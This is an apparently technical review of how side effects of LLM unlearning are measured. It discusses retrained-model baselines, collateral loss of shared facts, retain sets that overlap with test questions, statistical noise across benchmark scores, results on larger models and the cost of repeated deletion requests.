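Tang and Khanna (2026) ran something close to a control in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*. They add a term to existing methods that pushes the model's representations of forget-set examples away from those of retain-set examples. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with this term and the retain loss but no forget loss, and its TOFU utility fell from 0.666 to 0.637. A true control would also leave out the new term, so the fall could come from either that term or the retain loss.

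They then ran SimNPO for ten passes through the data, starting from this model. The resulting model scored 0.771 on a combined measure of forgetting and utility, compared with 0.688 for ten passes of SimNPO alone. But SimNPO alone reached 0.734 with the same total amount of training, so more than half of the apparent gain came from training longer.

### Limits of the retrained reference

When retraining is too expensive, Yoon and colleagues accept substitutes if researchers state which they used, such as a smaller retrained model or the last checkpoint from before the data entered training. Retraining is easier in benchmarks that add the knowledge to a model by fine-tuning, because researchers need only repeat the fine-tuning without the forget set. *DUSK* (2025) does this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

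*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that a TOFU model fine-tuned without the forget set still gave correct information in a considerable share of its answers about the missing authors. The paper suggests that the model inferred some facts from similar authors in its training data. An unlearned model that reveals nothing can therefore be further from the retrained model than one that reveals a little.

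TOFU's forget quality score tests whether the unlearned and retrained models have similar distributions of truth ratios on the forget set. It penalizes any departure from the retrained model, including forgetting too much. Tang and Khanna found that, on an 8-billion-parameter model, RMU left forget-set answers with the lowest average probability of any method, 0.003, and also had the worst forget quality. These results suggest that *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, is wrong to state that a model earns a high score by refusing or by giving forget-set answers low probabilities.

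Their own combined measure is more lenient because it counts a model as fully unlearned once it has moved as far from the original as the retrained model has, and ignores any movement beyond that. When they raised the strength of their new term from 0 to 1, the combined score rose from 0.688 to 0.785, but a gibberish classifier's average confidence that the model's forget-set answers were clean text fell from 0.87 to 0.59. They acknowledge that their forgetting score can reward degenerate text.

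For hazardous knowledge, a retrained model may be the wrong reference. A model retrained without the papers in WMDP's forget set would probably still learn much of the same biology from textbooks and other papers. Tang and Khanna use the accuracy expected from guessing, 25 per cent, as a stand-in. SimNPO lowered Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 44.0 to 28.9 per cent, about 80 per cent of the way to guessing. If a model with no cybersecurity training could still reach 30 per cent by ruling out implausible options, SimNPO would already have lowered accuracy too far.

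### Loss that follows from the request

Harmful and harmless uses of biology rely on some of the same facts. How a virus enters a cell matters to someone building a biological weapon, a vaccine researcher and a student revising for an exam.

As Dang and colleagues explain, WMDP's biology forget set contains the papers that the test questions were based on. Its retain set contains general biology papers, except those that a keyword filter links to the questions' topics. The filter keeps hazardous text out of the retain set, but it also removes harmless papers on the same topics, so the retain loss does little to preserve facts that hazardous and harmless papers share.

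There is a good argument for not counting the loss of shared facts against an unlearning method. A method that removes what the developer wanted removed shouldn't score worse than one that leaves it in place. Doshi and Stickland follow this logic by leaving the biology subjects out of the MMLU score when they test the removal of biology as a whole.

But the student loses the answer whatever the reason. If evaluators always excuse such losses, a developer could put any amount of harmless biology in the forget set and report no loss of capability. The loss can also create new risks. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities might fail to recognize and avoid similar ones in new settings.

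The shared loss is best treated as a consequence of the decision to unlearn, and only the excess as a fault of the method. A developer deciding whether to unlearn needs to know the full drop from the original model, while one choosing between two methods needs to know how much capability each removes beyond what the request requires.

Without a retrained model, nobody can measure the unavoidable part of a loss directly, but comparing methods gives an upper bound. If one method loses ten points on harmless virology and another loses four for the same degree of forgetting, at most four points are unavoidable. In Ling and colleagues' RA² experiment, for example, reversing the direction of the activation shift lost 19 points while forgetting stayed about the same, so those 19 points were avoidable.

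*DUSK* studies a clearer case, in which a fact appears in both the forget set and the retained documents. A model retrained without the forget set could still learn the fact from the retained documents, so losing it through unlearning is collateral damage.

### Damage from before unlearning

TOFU and MUSE first fine-tune a model on the material it will later have to forget. Fan and colleagues found that this step substantially lowered IFEval scores before any unlearning began. They attribute the drop to training too hard on the benchmark's narrow subject. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a toolkit that combines the main benchmarks, uses fine-tuned models for TOFU and MUSE but ordinary chat models for WMDP.

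Suppose a chat model follows 75 per cent of instructions, fine-tuning lowers this to 50, and unlearning lowers it to 48. The unlearned model scores 27 points below the chat model, but unlearning caused only two points of that loss. Even the two-point figure may understate the harm unlearning would do to a model that had not been fine-tuned, because fine-tuning could already have destroyed the skills that unlearning would have damaged. Fan and colleagues therefore consider general utility less informative on benchmarks that include this fine-tuning step, which is one reason they chose WMDP.

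### Retain sets that overlap with the test

A retain set can also make a model look better than it is. Zhao and colleagues used TruthfulQA as the retain set in their safety experiments. Training on TruthfulQA's answers tends to raise a model's score on that test, whether or not the model has become more truthful elsewhere. A KL penalty doesn't teach the answers, but it protects the model's performance on those questions more directly than on others.

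Practice can have a large effect. In Singh and colleagues' GradDiff run, the model gained more than 30 points on the retain questions. TOFU's utility score has the same weakness, because three of its nine numbers are based on questions about authors in the retain set.

Evaluators can avoid overlap between the retain set and the test by keeping some questions out of training and scoring only those. If the two already overlap, a control model trained on the same retain set shows how much of the score is due to that training.

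### Methods that stop at different points

A method can preserve utility by changing the model very little. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) tested models on GSM8K after they had unlearned 5 per cent of TOFU's authors. Gradient ascent scored 0.002, NPO 0.441 and RMU 0.471, but the paper reports that RMU had failed to remove the targeted knowledge.

Unequal forgetting also complicates the comparison between DPO and IDK+AP. Fan and colleagues attribute IDK+AP's larger drop in utility to its stricter loss function. But after DPO, the model's written answers still implied the correct one on 24 per cent of WMDP questions, compared with 7 per cent after IDK+AP and 70 per cent for the original model. Some of IDK+AP's extra drop in utility may therefore come from forgetting more.

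Researchers can match unlearning methods on either forgetting or utility, then compare them on the other. *DUSK* matches them on utility by stopping each method after the first pass through the data in which its score for retained knowledge falls below 70. The match is rough, because a method whose score collapses during a single pass could finish far below 70.

A curve of forgetting against utility over many settings is more informative than one stopping point. Fan and colleagues fitted such curves for RMU, SimNPO and DPO. RMU produced the most forgetting at reasonable levels of utility. SimNPO could produce more, but only with a much larger loss of utility.

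### Thirteen scores and their noise

A small change in a benchmark score may reflect nothing more than which questions the test happens to contain. Tang and Khanna compared two versions of the 3-billion-parameter model after it unlearned TOFU authors, one trained with SimNPO and the other with SimNPO plus their new term. They reported 13 scores, of which these are six:

| Test | SimNPO | SimNPO with new term | Change | Change in standard errors |
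|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.590 | 0.593 | +0.003 | 0.59 |
| GSM8K | 0.644 | 0.654 | +0.010 | 0.53 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.451 | 0.415 | −0.037 | 0.67 |
| MBPP (code) | 0.448 | 0.442 | −0.006 | 0.19 |
| ARC-Challenge, length-adjusted | 0.442 | 0.465 | +0.023 | 1.12 |
| IFEval, whole prompts, loose | 0.575 | 0.555 | −0.020 | 0.67 |

Eight of the 13 scores rose and five fell. Eleven have standard errors, and none of those changed by more than 1.2 of them.

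The largest fall was on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. The first model solved 74 and the second 68. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{164} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{164}} \approx 0.055$$

The 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 7. This test doesn't show that the new term did any harm, but it also can't rule out a 14-point loss, which would matter to anyone who uses the model for programming. Each model would have to attempt about 2,900 problems for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true drop of 3.7 points.

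Tang and Khanna conclude that the new term preserved general capability. That is reasonable for MMLU, where the interval excludes a loss of more than about one point, but HumanEval is too small to support the same conclusion for code.

The formula also does not account for both models having attempted the same problems. If the second model failed six problems that the first had solved, and solved no new ones, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. If it lost 26 and gained 20, the same net loss of six could easily be due to chance. Publishing the number of problems gained and lost would show which of these happened.

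Running more tests raises the risk of mistaking noise for a real change. With 13 independent tests and no real change, there is about a 45 per cent chance that at least one score moves by more than two standard errors.

None of the 13 comparisons measures the capability lost through unlearning, because both models had already unlearned the authors. Measuring that loss would require adding a column to the table for the model before unlearning.

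These standard errors also leave out differences between training runs. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeated unlearning on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with four random seeds and found that the results spread further apart as unlearning continued. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) shows that, for image classifiers, results can also depend on which trained model researchers start from, so they need several starting models as well as repeated unlearning runs.

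### Larger models

Most of the evidence on side effects comes from models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and *OpenUnlearning*'s standard TOFU models have 1, 3 and 8 billion. Fan and colleagues repeated one comparison on Qwen2.5-14B. After unlearning hazardous knowledge, NPO and RMU scored 0.72 and 0.76 on MMLU, but 0.00 and 0.90 on GSM8K, which tests written maths. The two methods were much closer on MMLU than in the 8-billion-parameter models, but the gap on GSM8K was even wider.

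On IFEval, NPO scored 0.14 and RMU 0.45. Fan and colleagues give no scores for the original Qwen model, so RMU's 0.45 could reflect a serious loss or none.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* tests the original Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base alongside the unlearned versions. The researchers removed 100 facts about Harry Potter characters, either alone or together with more than 500 supporting facts from which a model could infer them. They scored MMLU by ranking the answer options, and BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, by having the model write out its working. The table gives percentages for MMLU and then BBH.

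| Method and facts removed | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma4-31B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8 / 90.0 | 76.0 / 81.4 |
| Gradient ascent, 100 facts | 81.6 / 89.4 | 74.8 / 74.0 |
| Gradient ascent, with supporting facts | 81.4 / 87.4 | 73.8 / 0.0 |
| NPO, with supporting facts | 81.4 / 87.8 | 73.2 / 0.0 |
| SimNPO, with supporting facts | 80.6 / 88.6 | 73.0 / 70.6 |
| GradDiff, with supporting facts | 80.8 / 87.6 | 75.4 / 10.6 |

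Model size alone doesn't prevent the damage. Gradient ascent and NPO reduced Gemma's reasoning score to zero, while its MMLU score fell by less than three points. All the scores are multiples of 0.2 points, so each test may have used about 500 questions. If so, the MMLU drops are too small to distinguish from noise.

GradDiff lowered Gemma's BBH score by 71 points but reached only 0.208 on the paper's measure of forgetting, where 1 means that every route to the facts is blocked.

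Qwen lost far less than Gemma, and the amount of training doesn't explain why. The researchers kept each model from the last pass at which its accuracy on a separate utility test was above 80 per cent, or from the best pass if none qualified. With the supporting facts included, Qwen had five passes of gradient ascent and Gemma had one.

Gradient ascent on a forget set of 236 facts also lowered Qwen's BBH score, from 90.0 to 62.2 per cent, when the researchers trained small added matrices instead of all the weights and doubled the learning rate. Its MMLU score fell by less than two points. BBH requires an exact match, so some of these losses may come from answers in the wrong format. The study didn't test instruction following, chat quality or refusals.

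### Deployed systems

*SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning research, calls the harm to utility the most critical obstacle to deployment. Its concern is partly about repetition, because users keep sending deletion requests. If each request costs 3 per cent of the remaining utility, 20 requests cost about 45 per cent:

$$1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 0.46$$

Repeated requests also make it easy to choose the wrong baseline. Barez and colleagues note that each round starts from a model that earlier rounds have already degraded. After 20 rounds, an evaluator who compared each version only with the previous one would see 20 small losses and could miss the size of the total loss, so each version has to be compared with the model from before the first request.

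Tang and Khanna ran four unlearning requests in a row on news articles. With SimNPO, the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.475 after the first request to 0.298 after the fourth, a loss of 37 per cent. With their new term, it fell from 0.423 to 0.410, a loss of 3 per cent. Both percentages exclude any loss from the first request, after which the model with the new term already scored about five points lower than the SimNPO model. That model also forgot less thoroughly as the requests continued, while the SimNPO model forgot more.

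These experiments all use open models that researchers modified themselves, and none compares a commercial chatbot before and after unlearning. Outsiders could hardly make that comparison, because a provider may change many other things in the same update. The provider could run both versions, and a control, on the same sample of real conversations. If the system uses tools, the sample should also include the actions it takes. *K-Bench* criticizes TOFU, MUSE and WMDP for checking only one output channel for leaks, and a utility test that scores only the final reply would similarly miss a broken tool call.
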